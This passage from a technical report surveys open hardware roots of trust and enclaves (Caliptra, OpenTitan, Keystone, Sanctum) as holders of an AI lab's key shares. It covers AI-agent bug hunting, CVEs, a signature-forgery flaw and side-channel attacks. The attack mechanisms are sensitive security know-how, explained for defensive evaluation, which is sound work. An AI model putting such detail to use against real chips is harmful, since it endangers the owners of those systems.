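Caliptra's supporters have a good case for it over a closed root of trust from the same vendor. Bryankel reports that outside firms formally verify each release (prove mathematically that its logic has certain properties) and that independent reviewers examine it under an Open Compute Project program. The project publishes its tests and coverage reports. A lab can also write its checks once instead of learning each vendor's system. The owner can refuse an update, renew the identity and stop using the vendor's certificates after enrolment, which vendors of closed chips may not allow.

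All of this helps against honest mistakes by the vendor, and much of it also helps against a theft after the lab has enrolled its chips. It helps far less if the vendor is dishonest or an attacker already controls the vendor's systems. Either could alter the silicon or the ROM, or have the provisioning CA certify a software imitation of a chip before the lab's first enrolment.

Vendors are starting to offer more evidence about their supply chains, but they sign that evidence themselves. AMD's *Why Device Provenance Matters* describes a service that gives customers a record of where a chip was made, down to the wafer and the position on it. The record should help a buyer detect counterfeits and chips from unofficial channels. But AMD certifies the record through its own certificate system, so the record adds no protection against someone who controls AMD's keys. A record signed by the foundry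 or an independent inspector would add more protection.

A lab should therefore treat Caliptra in an AMD processor as a better source of evidence about an AMD machine, but not as independent of AMD. If one key share sits in an AMD enclave and another is released based on an attestation from Caliptra in the same processor, an attacker with AMD's keys may get both shares.

Axiado endorses the identity of its Caliptra-based processor on an AMD server, so stealing AMD's keys would not be enough to forge that identity. This separation comes from having a second vendor, so a closed Axiado chip would provide it too.

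## Bugs and side channels found in Caliptra and OpenTitan

Certificates and owner signatures protect a key share only if the chip's code and circuits do what their designers intended. Both projects publish their source, which has let outsiders find many mistakes. Nobody appears to have published an attack that extracts a secret from a production Caliptra or OpenTitan chip. However, most published evidence comes from source code, simulations and FPGAs (chips that engineers can reconfigure to imitate another design), and very little from finished chips.

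### Sixty-four bugs found by AI agents

MacDonald and colleagues ran the broadest search, using a system of AI agents called MJOLNIR on Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT, a related project that writes firmware for security chips on server boards. The search covered six codebases totaling 72,200 lines. Maintainers confirmed 64 of the findings as previously unknown, security-relevant bugs.

Ordinary bug-hunting tools wait for a program to crash, which works badly here. One Caliptra bug let unprivileged callers use commands reserved for privileged ones without corrupting any memory. Other code looks wrong but is deliberate. OpenTitan stores true and false as 0x739 and 0x1d4, which differ in eight bits, so that one flipped bit can't turn a "no" into a "yes". MJOLNIR therefore gives its agents each project's threat model, and they work in this order:

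1. One agent surveys the project and summarizes its conventions.
2. Separate agents each audit one source file and list suspected bugs.
3. Another agent merges duplicates.
4. A skeptical reviewer rejects findings that the source code does not support.
5. For each remaining finding, an agent tries to write a test that triggers the bug with the project's own tools. It may not change the code under test.
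6. The reviewer checks the test and its output.

| Code | Findings confirmed | Findings rejected | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caliptra runtime firmware (nine scans) | 37 | 2 | $656 |
| Caliptra companion processor (MCU) | 9 | 1 | $114 |
| Caliptra component that derives identities for the rest of the chip | 0 | 0 | $39 |
| OpenTitan ROM_EXT | 3 | 0 | $47 |
| OpenTitan Earl Grey, top-level RTL | 5 | 0 | $146 |
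| OpenPRoT services | 10 | 1 | $60 |

On Caliptra's runtime firmware, all 24 findings the pipeline produced with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash were correct according to the expert labels, as were 10 of a sample of 12 with Gemini 4 Argon and all 3 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. A single agent using Flash without the pipeline had a precision of only 67% to 79%.

The total of 64 counts some bugs more than once, because the 37 findings in the runtime firmware come from repeated scans of the same code. The 24 Flash findings were 16 different issues, according to the paper's rough matching of code locations. The 64 findings represent 43 to 54 distinct bugs, depending on how much the other models' findings overlap with Flash's.

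MacDonald and colleagues also define a bug broadly. A finding counts if an attacker's input can violate one of the project's security objectives, or if the code omits a countermeasure that the threat model requires, even if nobody has shown an attack on real hardware. Two of the Caliptra maintainers who labeled findings disagreed about what should count. Of the 56 findings from MJOLNIR and the simpler agents that both judged, the first rejected 15. The second, who gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit the bug by itself, rejected 32. Their agreement was no better than chance, and MacDonald and colleagues settled the disputes by going back to the source code. Under the second maintainer's standard, the total would be much lower.

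The paper gives no severity ratings for the 64 bugs and withholds the details until the projects fix them, so a lab can't tell how many would endanger a key share. The eight in OpenTitan deserve the most attention. A flaw in ROM_EXT could expose a stored share, and only the Silicon Creator can sign a fix. The five RTL bugs would be permanent in any chip that has them, and the paper does not report whether the chips now on sale do.

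The team measured what MJOLNIR misses using 34 security-relevant bugs in Caliptra's core firmware that developers had fixed after the Gemini models' training data ended. MJOLNIR reported 10 of them with Flash and 17 with Argon, compared with 7 and 12 for the best single agent. It reported none of the seven that concerned extra hardening, such as erasing a secret from memory after use. With Flash, the agents initially found 18 of the 34 bugs, but the skeptical reviewer rejected 8 of those.

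Repeated scans also kept finding new issues. Five Flash scans of the runtime firmware found 25 distinct issues, 16 of them in only one scan and 5 in exactly two. Ecologists use the number of species seen once or twice to estimate how many they have not yet seen. Their formula gives a total of 25 + (4/5) × 16² / (2 × 5), or about 45 issues. Further Flash scans would therefore probably find about 20 more, but would still miss other kinds of bugs.

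The authors are close to both projects. Four of the five did the work at Google, a partner in Caliptra and OpenTitan. One author lists Caliptra as an affiliation, and CHIPS Alliance names another, Miguel Osorio, as a Google speaker on Caliptra's tests. The authors know the code well, but they also settled disputes about their own tool's results. The maintainers, however, had little reason to confirm nonexistent bugs in their own projects.

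### A ROM that could load code it had not checked

Five of the 34 known bugs are listed in the public CVE catalog of security flaws. The most serious for attestation is CVE-2026-11835, because it is in Caliptra's boot ROM and makes altered firmware look genuine. It affects only chips in subsystem mode, where Caliptra controls secure boot.

The flaw concerns updates that Caliptra installs while the server stays on. In simplified form:

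1. Caliptra receives the address in the larger chip's memory where the new firmware is waiting.
2. The ROM reads the firmware there and checks it.
3. The ROM copies the firmware into Caliptra's own memory and starts it.

The ROM should have accepted only the staging area defined in the chip's settings, but it did not check the address. An attacker who controlled another processor on the chip could point the ROM to memory that this processor could still write to, leave genuine firmware there for the second step, and replace it before the third. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026), attestation would still report the original firmware's hash.

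A key-share holder that checks this hash against a list of approved versions would accept the chip. Caliptra's signing keys also depend on the measured hash, so the altered firmware would presumably get the genuine version's key and could sign false statements about the rest of the chip.

The attacker needs control of the companion processor, the MCU, which must have access to unprotected memory that Caliptra can read. Mainly for this reason, the flaw has a severity of only 5.6 out of 10. But another Caliptra bug offered a way to take over the MCU. OSV's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, describes an error in the runtime firmware that let someone bypass Caliptra's check on MCU updates. Its severity is 7.2, and it too requires high privileges. An attacker might have been able to use the two flaws one after the other, though nobody appears to have demonstrated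 this. Chip makers can close this route to the MCU by updating the runtime firmware, but the update doesn't change the ROM.

No vendor appears to have said whether any manufactured chip contains the vulnerable ROM. OSV's *Caliptra Update-Reset Secure-Boot Bypass via Attacker-Chosen AXI Staging Address (TOCTOU)* (2026) lists affected releases from February and March 2026. Turning a finished design into a product usually takes many months, so few such chips, if any, can be in data centers yet. Axiado's processors use the passive profile of version 1.0, so this flaw does not affect them.

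A lab that buys a chip with Caliptra 2.1 should ask for the exact ROM version, because nothing measures the ROM and so attestation can't show which version the chip has. The hardware version isn't enough, because the project numbers the RTL, the ROM and the updatable firmware separately, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases*. The public records are also inconsistent about which ROM is safe. NVD lists versions 2.1.0 through 2.1.1 as affected, while OSV lists 2.1.1 as both the last affected version and the fixed one.

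Judging by the descriptions in MacDonald and colleagues' list, at least 10 of the 34 known bugs were in the ROM. In one, the ROM failed to lock some of the chip's identity keys against overwriting. In another, it let the factory procedure that writes the device secret run while debug access was requested. A chip made with the February 2026 ROM would have these bugs permanently, although the rest of the chip might make some hard to exploit.

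### Power measurements on Adams Bridge

A chip that follows its design can still leak secrets through a side channel, such as its power consumption or radio emissions. Researchers have studied these leaks most closely in Adams Bridge, the part of Caliptra that runs the quantum-resistant algorithms. If Adams Bridge leaked an ML-DSA signing key, an attacker could forge half of Caliptra's evidence.

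In 2025, Karabulut and Azarderakhsh published the first such attack in *Efficient CPA Attack on Hardware Implementation of ML-DSA*. The attacker records the circuit's power consumption while it signs thousands of known messages. For each possible value of a small piece of the key, the attacker calculates how many bits would flip inside the circuit for each message. The value whose predicted bit flips best match the recorded power consumption is probably correct. The attacker then repeats the process for the next piece.

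The attack needed only 10,000 recordings, called traces, and recovered the targeted pieces with 99.99% success. A safety feature made it easier: the circuit clears its registers to zero after use, and the number of bits that flip depends on the secret being erased. Adams Bridge also signed the same message the same way every time, without fresh randomness that would have obscured the pattern.

The paper's abstract claims that an attacker can extract the secret keys, but its list of contributions includes only "partial secret key coefficients". The attacked version of Adams Bridge also had no protection against power analysis. According to *Why “Adams Bridge” Leaks* (Saarinen, 2025), that version dated from late October 2024 and ran on an FPGA.

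Adams Bridge's designers at Microsoft have since added two protections. Masking splits a secret value into random parts, so that no single part reveals it. Shuffling changes the order of the calculations. To save space, the designers masked only one multiplication step and the first stage of the conversion that follows it, and relied on shuffling for the remaining stages of that conversion. Even this partial masking makes the accelerator six times as large and signing 37% slower, according to Bisheh-Niasar and Karabulut, in *Adam’s Bridge Side-Channel Protection*. (This is Emre Karabulut of Microsoft. The attack paper is by Merve Karabulut.)

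The Microsoft team tested the protected parts on an FPGA, using a million power traces to compare runs with a fixed input against runs with random inputs. A t-statistic above 4.5 or below −4.5 means that power use depends on the data and the circuit may be leaking. In their tests, t stayed within these limits.

Saarinen found much larger t-values in a simulation of the complete signing operation. The simulation counted how many bits changed in each clock cycle, using version 1.0 of the design and 11,000 traces. The highest t-value was 185.5, where the circuit loads the secret key without masking. T-values also reached 80.9 in the multiplication step that the designers had meant to mask.

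The results may be compatible. The Microsoft team tested two steps on noisy physical hardware, perhaps in a later version, while Saarinen's simulation had no noise and included the unprotected loading of the key. Saarinen did not recover a key, and pointed out that the circuit moves many bits at once, so an attacker might learn little about any one of them.

*Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* (Iskander and Kirah, 2026) is harder to use. Iskander and Kirah examined the designers' claim that attacking one basic operation of the conversion would take about 2⁴⁶ guesses for ML-DSA. They found that the shuffling chooses among only 64 orders per layer, whereas a full shuffle of 64 items would have about 2²⁹⁶. This follows directly from the RTL, so anyone can check it.

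Many of their other results have changed, and the third version of the paper opens with several pages of corrections. Earlier versions reported that a group of masked registers passed the leakage test with a t of 3.36. With corrected inputs, the same group fails, with a t of 5.98 for 1,000 traces of each type and 13.18 for 10,000, but the measurement also includes an unmasked stage, which may be the source of the leak. The third version also withdraws a claim that masking three layers in the middle would make the key unrecoverable. It still reports a 37-bit gap between its attack model and the designers', but states that this does not reduce an attacker's total work and that no key was recovered. A related paper, *The 1-Bit Barrier is Universal* (Iskander and Kirah, 2026), describes its formal result as weaker than a claim that Adams Bridge is insecure.

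| Analysis | What supplied the traces | Traces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karabulut and Azarderakhsh | FPGA, unprotected version | 10,000 | Recovered parts of the key |
| Bisheh-Niasar and Karabulut | FPGA, protected steps only | 1,000,000 | No leak above the threshold |
| Saarinen | Simulation of the whole signing operation | 11,000 | Strong leak, no key |
| Iskander and Kirah | Simulation of one part of signing | 20,000 | Leak, no key |

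None of these analyses measured a manufactured chip that contains Caliptra. Measuring one would probably be harder, because Caliptra takes up a tiny part of a processor whose other circuits also draw power. The attacker also needs physical access and must make the chip sign thousands of different, known messages. A share holder that requires both of Caliptra's signatures is protected against this attack, because a forger would also need the P-384 key.

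Saarinen also found a problem in how Adams Bridge checks signatures. The hardware returns 64 bytes, and the firmware accepts the signature if they match the signature's first 64 bytes. For some malformed signatures, the hardware stops early and returns 64 zeros. An attacker could therefore forge a signature for any message and any public key by starting one of these malformed signatures with 64 zeros.

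Caliptra's developers had added a firmware check for this case in March 2025, but the hardware's documentation did not mention that users needed one, so a company that used Adams Bridge in another product could have missed this requirement. Saarinen suspected that an attacker could skip the check with a well-timed voltage glitch, but could not test this because the firmware was unfinished.

### Laboratory tests of OpenTitan silicon

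Glitches and laser pulses are difficult to study from source code. MJOLNIR can report that a countermeasure is missing, but its tests run on ordinary computers and can't show whether a physical fault would succeed, which requires testing the finished chip in a laboratory.

*Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, describes tests on engineering samples and production chips, done in cooperation with Google and lowRISC. The team removed the packaging with acid and precision milling to expose the silicon. It located sensitive circuits by the faint light they emit, measured power and radio leakage, and tried to cause errors with lasers and electromagnetic pulses. The targets included the Ibex processor, the OTBN coprocessor, the memory and the cryptographic blocks. The team assumed a very capable attacker with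 physical access.

This is the most relevant kind of evidence for someone who fears that a thief will steal a chip holding a key share. However, Fraunhofer AISEC has published only a description of the work. It calls the security model robust and says the project aimed to identify vulnerabilities and ways to harden the chip, but it lists no vulnerabilities, success rates or trace counts, so it isn't clear how long the chip resisted a laser or whether the team extracted a key. The laboratory site is certified at the highest level of the Common Criteria standard, but that certificate covers the laboratory, not the chip.

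The tests also used firmware that lowRISC wrote for them, and a lab's own code for releasing a share could leak in ways that this firmware did not. The project has published its test software, so a lab with the right equipment, or a company it hires, could repeat the measurements on the lab's own chips and firmware. Before relying on an Earl Grey chip against physical theft, a lab should either do that or ask Google and lowRISC for the full results under a confidentiality agreement.

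### Whether openness makes the chips safer

Some of this work would have been possible on a closed chip. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) records an early audit of Caliptra that Microsoft paid for, and a vendor of closed chips could hire the same consultants or run MJOLNIR on its private code. Openness made the biggest difference for people who had no agreement with the projects. Saarinen could simulate the whole accelerator and trace each leak to a named signal in the circuit without asking anyone for permission. But publishing a design doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine its less interesting parts, and all the independent side-channel studies described here concern one block, Adams Bridge.

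The projects seem to fix bugs quickly once they know about them. Two consultants spent 30 working days on the 2023 audit in August and September, and NCC Group confirmed that the developers had correctly fixed every reported finding by October 13. MJOLNIR now runs automatically on proposed changes in three repositories and scanned more than 800 changes in four months. An early prototype had already found one of the five bugs with a CVE entry. OSV's *CVE-2026-7328* (2026) describes how a privileged attacker could use that bug to make Caliptra stop working.

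Attackers can scan the same code with the same tools. MJOLNIR is open source, and the scans behind all 64 confirmed findings cost about $1,060 in model fees. An attacker also needs only one useful bug and doesn't have to convince a maintainer that it matters. OpenTitan's developers expect such attacks, and lowRISC (2026) says it designed the next chip, Earl Grey 2, to withstand "AI-accelerated" attacks.

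Public fixes create a further risk because each one shows an attacker where the old code was weak. Of the 34 known bugs, 22 were security bugs that the developers fixed without a CVE entry. An attacker could learn of these from the change log, but a company that only follows security advisories would miss them. MacDonald and colleagues found them by going through 295 changes, which one person could manage and an AI agent could do easily.

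Old firmware can also remain usable after a bug is fixed. Caliptra rejects firmware whose security version number is too low, but CHIPS Alliance's release table lists this number as 0 for every version from 1.0 to 2.1. If a chip vendor doesn't raise the number when it ships the fixed firmware, the chip will still accept the vulnerable version. Holders of key shares should keep their own list of approved firmware hashes and promptly remove old versions from it.

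The value of openness for ROM and RTL depends mostly on when bugs are found. A bug is easy to fix before the chip maker orders its masks, but one found a month later is permanent in that generation of chips, and it is public. If a bug found that late is in Caliptra's shared ROM, a lab that holds key shares on chips from two vendors that use the ROM would lose some of the independence it sought by splitting them.

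Closed chips have permanent flaws too, but these usually come to light later, sometimes when the vendor discloses them. Espressif's *[ROM-764] Secure Boot Verification Failure Caused by Incorrect Buffer Address in ROM*, a notice about a microcontroller, reports that secure boot can fail because the ROM uses the wrong memory address. The only workaround is to leave secure boot off, and the fix requires a new revision of the chip. In other cases outsiders have to find the flaw by experiment or reverse engineering. MacDonald and colleagues cite the boot ROMs of Apple devices and the Nintendo Switch, where permanent flaws became public after customers already had the products. Research on the Mior and DDRop attacks likewise studied AMD and Intel processors that were already on the market.

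The number of published bugs is a poor way to compare an open chip with a closed one. A closed security processor with no known flaws may be better built than Caliptra, or people may have examined it less closely, and a buyer usually can't tell which. With an open chip, the buyer can at least get the ROM version from the vendor before ordering, check it against the public list of later fixes, and wait for the next revision if a bug still in that ROM would expose the key share.

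## Sanctum and Keystone: enclaves on RISC-V processors

Earl Grey has only 128 KiB of working memory, and Caliptra runs only its consortium's firmware. An enclave on a general-purpose RISC-V processor gives a lab far more room for the program that checks evidence and releases a key share. Two academic projects, Sanctum from MIT and Keystone from the University of California, Berkeley, worked out how to build such enclaves from open parts. Sanctum adds small circuits to the processor, while Keystone needs only features that standard RISC-V processors have.

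Sanctum and Keystone both rely on a security monitor, a small program that runs in the processor's most privileged mode, beneath the operating system. The operating system still decides which memory an enclave gets and when the enclave runs. The monitor checks those decisions and sets the hardware registers that enforce them. Intel's SGX does much of this work in closed microcode. The Sanctum and Keystone monitors are open source, so outsiders can study them and the machine's owner can fix a bug without waiting for the chip maker.

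### Sanctum: keeping memory accesses private

In *Sanctum*, Costan, Lebedev and Devadas (2016) set out to stop a kind of attack that SGX's threat model excludes, in which an attacker learns a secret from the memory addresses a program uses. For example, if a program reads one table entry when a bit of a key is 0 and another when the bit is 1, anyone who learns the address can infer the bit.

On SGX, a malicious operating system can track which memory pages an enclave uses, because it manages the page tables, which translate a program's addresses into physical ones. Other software can get finer detail through the shared cache. It fills the cache with its own data, lets the enclave run, and then times its own reads to detect which data the enclave has pushed out.

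Sanctum stores each enclave's page tables in the enclave's own memory, where the operating system can't read them. An added circuit rejects any entry in those tables that points outside the enclave. The enclave also handles its own page faults, the errors that occur when a page is missing, so the operating system doesn't see those either.

To protect the cache, Sanctum divides memory into regions. A processor uses certain bits of a physical address to decide where in the cache the data goes. Each region has its own fixed values for some of those bits, so data from two regions never goes in the same place. The monitor gives each region to a single enclave or to the operating system.

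On an ordinary processor, each of the eight regions in the paper's example of a computer with 256 KB of memory would be scattered in eight separate 4 KB pieces. Sanctum rotates some address bits on their way to the cache, which turns each region into one 32 KB block. The monitor also empties each core's own small caches whenever the core enters or leaves an enclave.

Network cards and other devices can read memory without going through a processor core. Sanctum restricts them to one approved range.

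Costan and colleagues report that the extra hardware adds 500 logic gates per core, or 0.78%. The parts they list add up to 1,450 gates, which would be about 2.3%, but either figure is small. They kept the monitor under 5,000 lines of C++ so that researchers could verify it rigorously. They note that verifying 9,000 lines of the seL4 microkernel took 20 person-years, and that Linux has over 17 million lines.

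Sanctum's threat model assumes that the attacker controls the operating system and any hypervisor, can start malicious enclaves and can direct devices to read memory. It also covers an owner who lies about which monitor the computer is running. It excludes physical attacks, hardware faults that software can trigger, and timing attacks based on competition for memory bandwidth. Sanctum also doesn't protect an enclave that leaks its own secrets, for instance by taking longer to answer when a key bit is 1.

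Costan and colleagues measured Sanctum's slowdown on a simulated four-core processor with 11 standard test programs. With a quarter of the shared cache, an enclave ran most of the memory-heavy programs less than 3% slower than an unprotected processor with the whole cache. The largest slowdown was 23%, for a program that depends heavily on the cache and had only an eighth of it. A program that releases key shares uses tens of kilobytes of memory, so a smaller cache would hardly affect it.

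A share could also be stored the way Sanctum stores its monitor's attestation key. At boot, as in DICE, code in ROM derives a key from the monitor's hash and a secret in the processor. Sanctum encrypts the attestation key with this derived key and keeps it in ordinary flash memory. A share encrypted in the same way would survive a restart, but the lab would have to move it before each monitor update, which changes the derived key.

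### Keystone: enclaves on unmodified processors

*Keystone* (Lee, Kohlbrenner and colleagues, 2020) builds its enclaves on physical memory protection (PMP), a standard RISC-V feature. RISC-V processors that can run Linux have three main privilege modes: machine mode for the lowest-level firmware, supervisor mode for the operating system and user mode for applications. PMP is a set of registers that only machine mode can change. Each PMP entry covers a range of physical memory, from 4 bytes to all of it, and determines whether supervisor and user mode may read, write or run code there.

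If several entries cover an address, the one with the lowest number applies. If no entry covers it, the processor denies access. Each core has its own set of entries, so a range can be accessible on one core but not on another.

Keystone's monitor runs in machine mode. Each enclave contains an application in user mode and its own runtime, a very small operating system, in supervisor mode. The runtime manages the enclave's page tables and handles its page faults, so the main operating system can't observe them. Keystone thus has private page tables, as Sanctum does, without needing Sanctum's extra circuits. Its cache partitioning depends on what the chip offers.

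### From creation to destruction

Suppose a lab wants to run its release program as an enclave. Lee and colleagues and Keystone's documentation describe the stages:

1. **Creation.** The operating system finds a contiguous block of memory and loads the runtime, the application and the first page tables into it. It then calls the monitor, which makes sure that the block doesn't overlap with the monitor or another enclave. The monitor closes the block with a PMP entry and interrupts the other cores so that they close it too.
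2. **Measurement.** The monitor goes through the page tables and rejects invalid or duplicate mappings. It hashes the contents of each page with the page's virtual address and the enclave's settings. It leaves out physical addresses, which can differ from one start to the next.
3. **Entry.** The monitor saves the operating system's state, opens the enclave's memory on one core and closes the rest of memory to that core. It also sets a timer so that the enclave can't occupy the core forever.
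4. **Exit.** When the enclave stops or an interrupt arrives, the monitor saves the enclave's state and switches the permissions back. The operating system can resume the enclave later.
5. **Destruction.** The monitor clears the enclave's memory, frees its PMP entry and returns the memory to the operating system.

The monitor closes the memory before measuring it, so the operating system can't swap a page after the monitor has hashed it.

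For a system with only one enclave, the table shows the PMP entries on the core that runs it. The entries are based on Keystone's documentation of the monitor.

| Stage | First entry (monitor's memory) | Second entry (enclave's memory) | Last entry | What the software above the monitor can access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-on | Not set | Not set | Not set | Nothing |
| Monitor has started | Deny | Not set | Allow all memory | Operating system: all except the monitor |
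| Enclave created | Deny | Deny | Allow all memory | Operating system: all except the monitor and the enclave |
| Enclave running | Deny | Allow | Allow the shared buffer only | Enclave: its own memory and the shared buffer |
| Enclave stopped | Deny | Deny | Allow all memory | Operating system: all except the monitor and the enclave |
| Enclave destroyed | Deny | Free | Allow all memory | Operating system: all except the monitor |

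The last entry can allow access to all memory without exposing the enclave, because the earlier entries take priority. While the enclave runs on one core, its entry on the other cores still denies access.

The shared buffer is the enclave's only connection to the outside. If the application needs a file or a network message, the runtime passes the request to the operating system through the buffer and copies the answer back. The operating system could return false or outdated information, such as a wrong date that makes an expired certificate seem valid, or an old copy of the lab's list of banned servers. The release program therefore has to check everything it receives, much as Earl Grey's firmware has to treat its host as untrusted.

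### Code size, speed and boards

Keystone's machine-mode code has about 10,700 lines: 1,600 for the monitor itself, 400 for code specific to the test board, 4,000 for a cryptographic library, and the rest for existing code that handles booting and errors. Eyrie, the project's own runtime, adds between 1,800 and 3,600 lines depending on its features, and the lab's program and its libraries add more. A lab could instead use seL4 as the runtime, which Lee and colleagues got working by changing 290 lines.

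They measured the cost of the protection on a HiFive Unleashed, a development board with a 1 GHz processor:

| Test | Effect of running in an enclave |
|---|---|
| Processor and memory benchmarks | Within 0.7% of normal speed |
| Writing and reading files | Throughput 36% and 41% lower on average |
| Nine image-recognition networks | From 3% faster to 7% slower |
| Benchmarks with half the shared cache reserved for the enclave | Up to 128% slower |

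The first row excludes the time to create and destroy the enclave. Creation is slow because the monitor hashes every page in unoptimized software, which takes about 2 million cycles per page on this board. At 1 GHz, creating an enclave for a 1 MB release program with 4 KB pages would take about half a second, which is acceptable for a program that starts rarely. Signing an attestation takes 0.7 to 1.6 million cycles, or around a millisecond at the same speed.

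These results are weak evidence about running a frontier model. The largest network tested had 36.5 million parameters, and a trillion-parameter model would be about 27,000 times as large. In the 2020 version of Keystone, an enclave also couldn't use several cores in parallel. Keystone is much better suited to holding a key share than to running a model that large.

The HiFive Unleashed was the only manufactured processor on which Lee and colleagues tested Keystone, and its chip design is closed. They also ran Keystone on three open-source processor designs, but simulated those on rented FPGAs. Keystone's documentation later added CVA6, another open processor design, to its list of supported boards. A lab that wants both an open enclave framework and an open processor would therefore have to find or make a suitable chip, or use an FPGA.

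### Attestation without a root of trust

A Keystone attestation consists of two signed reports. According to Keystone's *Attestation*, the device's root key signs the first, which contains the monitor's hash and public key. The monitor's key signs the second, which contains the enclave's initial hash and up to 1 KB of data that the enclave chooses.

When the lab first sends the enclave a share, it would encrypt the share with a public key that the enclave supplies in this data. An elliptic-curve key easily fits into 1 KB, but a public key for the stronger versions of the quantum-resistant ML-KEM is too large, so the enclave would have to include the key's hash and send the key separately. Keystone signs with Ed25519, an elliptic-curve scheme whose signatures a large quantum computer could forge.

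The weak point is the device's root key. Lee and colleagues assume that the manufacturer has put a secret key into the processor and that trusted boot code uses it to attest to the monitor each time the machine starts. Keystone can't provide this root of trust by itself. In their tests, Lee and colleagues simulated it and the random-number generator because the hardware was missing.

For such tests, the project supplies a key pair that developers can build into the bootloader. The private key is in the public source code, so anyone can use it to sign reports for an enclave that doesn't exist. A lab that accepted one of these reports could send its key share to an ordinary program on an attacker's laptop.

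According to the project's description, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Keystone*, nobody had designed or manufactured a root of trust specifically for Keystone as of April 2025. *Sanctorum*, a monitor that can run on both Sanctum and Keystone systems, also needs a root of trust, because it requires a trustworthy random-number generator and a key pair from a secure boot process.

A lab could generate its own root key for each board and record the public half. This would avoid using the published test key, but the private key must still be stored where an attacker can't read it. If it's in ordinary flash memory, someone with a few minutes' access to the board could copy it and impersonate the enclave from then on.

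An OpenTitan chip on the same board could store the key and check the boot code, although the lab would have to integrate it. The chip and the enclave shouldn't then count as two independent share holders, because an attacker who takes over the chip could read its share and also vouch for a false monitor, which could read the enclave's share.

The enclave also has to keep its share when the power goes off. Lee and colleagues write that the monitor can implement sealed storage and protection against rollback, but the basic monitor functions in their paper include neither. They suggest keeping counters in the monitor's memory, which loses its contents when the machine is switched off, so the counters would protect against rollback only until the next restart. A lab would need a counter in permanent, tamper-resistant storage, such as the flash inside an OpenTitan chip.

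### Limits on memory and physical protection

The number of PMP entries limits how many enclaves can exist at once. The monitor needs two entries, and each enclave normally needs one even while it isn't running. The processors that Lee and colleagues considered had at most 16 entries, which leaves room for up to 14 enclaves. This limit would matter to a cloud company that wanted to rent out hundreds of enclaves on one server, but a key-share holder needs only one enclave.

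Each PMP entry covers one continuous range, so an enclave's memory normally has to be in one piece. Keystone can enlarge an enclave while it runs, but only if the operating system can free the memory next to the enclave's. Free memory on a busy machine tends to be scattered, which would rarely be a problem for a release program of a few megabytes but could be for a model that needs hundreds of gigabytes.

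PMP also checks only memory accesses made by the processor cores. A malicious operating system could program a network card to copy the enclave's memory, unless the chip has a separate filter like Sanctum's. Keystone's documentation lists a "System PMP" as unsupported. Before putting a key share on a board, a lab would have to find out whether any device can read the enclave's memory directly.

Keystone doesn't encrypt memory by default, so an attacker who attaches a probe to the memory chips could read a key share directly. The project explains that fast hardware encryption would require a proprietary memory controller. Intel's and AMD's enclaves do encrypt their memory, although the DDRop attack bypassed that protection.

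Lee and colleagues' partial solution is to run the enclave entirely in memory inside the processor chip. The HiFive board can set aside up to 2 MB for this. In tests with 1 MB, programs that fit ran at normal speed. Larger programs were extremely slow because they had to move encrypted pages in and out. A sorting benchmark took about 270 times as long, and another test hadn't finished after about 10 hours.

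A compact release program could fit into 1 MB, so this protection suits a share holder much better than a model. It was incomplete in the 2020 version, though. The software that detects tampering with pages outside the chip was only partly finished. The monitor, which takes up less than 150 KB, should also run from on-chip memory, but that would have required a modified bootloader. The threat model also excludes attacks on the inside of the chip package, which OpenTitan's sensors and duplicate processor are meant to resist.

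Lee and colleagues also assume that the monitor, the runtime and the application have no bugs, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. They had no meaningful defense against Spectre-style attacks, although simple processors such as the one on the HiFive board are largely immune.

### MI6, Penglai and CURE

Later research designs removed some of these limits by changing the hardware again. *MI6* (2019), by Bourgeat, Lebedev and colleagues, extends Sanctum to a faster processor that runs instructions out of order and predicts which ones will come next. It adds an instruction that clears the traces of earlier work from a core, so those traces can't leak information between an enclave and the software that runs after it.

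Penglai, which Feng, Lu and colleagues presented in 2021, addresses the shortage of PMP entries. It keeps page tables in an area that only the monitor can change, so the monitor can protect memory page by page. This allows many more enclaves, and their memory doesn't have to be contiguous. Penglai also adds hardware to encrypt memory and detect tampering.

*CURE* (2021), by Bahmani, Brasser and colleagues, adds filters to the connections inside the chip so that the monitor can reserve a device for one enclave and block other devices from reaching that enclave's memory. An enclave in CURE can be part of a program, a full program with its own runtime, or code in the most privileged mode.

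A lab can't add any of these designs to a RISC-V board it already owns, because all three need a modified processor. For servers, the RISC-V community has since turned to protecting whole virtual machines, with a specification called CoVE.

### The end of active development

Keystone (2018) announced its first public release in December 2018. The project later joined the Confidential Computing Consortium, a Linux Foundation group whose members include Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, and its developers said they were trying to make it ready for production. In June 2026, the Confidential Computing Consortium (2026) reported that its technical committee had voted to move Keystone to emeritus status, "marking the end of its active lifecycle" within the consortium. Anyone can still use the code under its open-source license, and the consortium would allow a revival if enough people were interested.

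Keystone appears to have no publicly known production use. The project's list of users consists of academic papers and one industrial prototype, which Seagate presented in 2020. Keystone's *Getting Started* warns that the software is neither mature nor formally verified, and recommends it only for research.

A lab that used Keystone for a real key share would therefore have to maintain the monitor itself, follow new attacks on RISC-V processors and write its own fixes. At around 2,000 lines, the monitor and its board-specific code are small enough for a few engineers to understand thoroughly. It would probably be harder to find a board with a trustworthy root key, a good source of random numbers and a filter for devices.

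## Confidential virtual machines on RISC-V: the CoVE specification and ACE

Keystone protects a single program, but cloud companies mostly rent out whole virtual machines. The RISC-V community's standard for protecting these, CoVE (Confidential VM Extension), first appeared in 2022 and is still a draft. IBM has built a security monitor called ACE that follows a simplified version of CoVE and runs on an existing board.

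### From single programs to whole machines

Ordinary server software is hard to run in an enclave like Keystone's because Linux programs start other programs, share memory with them and constantly call the operating system, which is outside the enclave. *NACRE* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a special runtime has to recreate these functions inside the enclave or coordinate them across its boundary. A confidential virtual machine contains its own Linux kernel, so existing software can run unchanged. RISC-V International, which maintains the RISC-V standards, gave this as the reason for CoVE's focus on virtual machines.

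The disadvantage is that the protected area contains much more code. A bug in the guest's Linux kernel, which is far larger than Keystone's runtime, could expose a key share. A lab that only wants to hold a share could run a smaller operating system in the virtual machine. To run a model, it would probably need Linux for the accelerator's drivers.

### Two managers and a table for each domain

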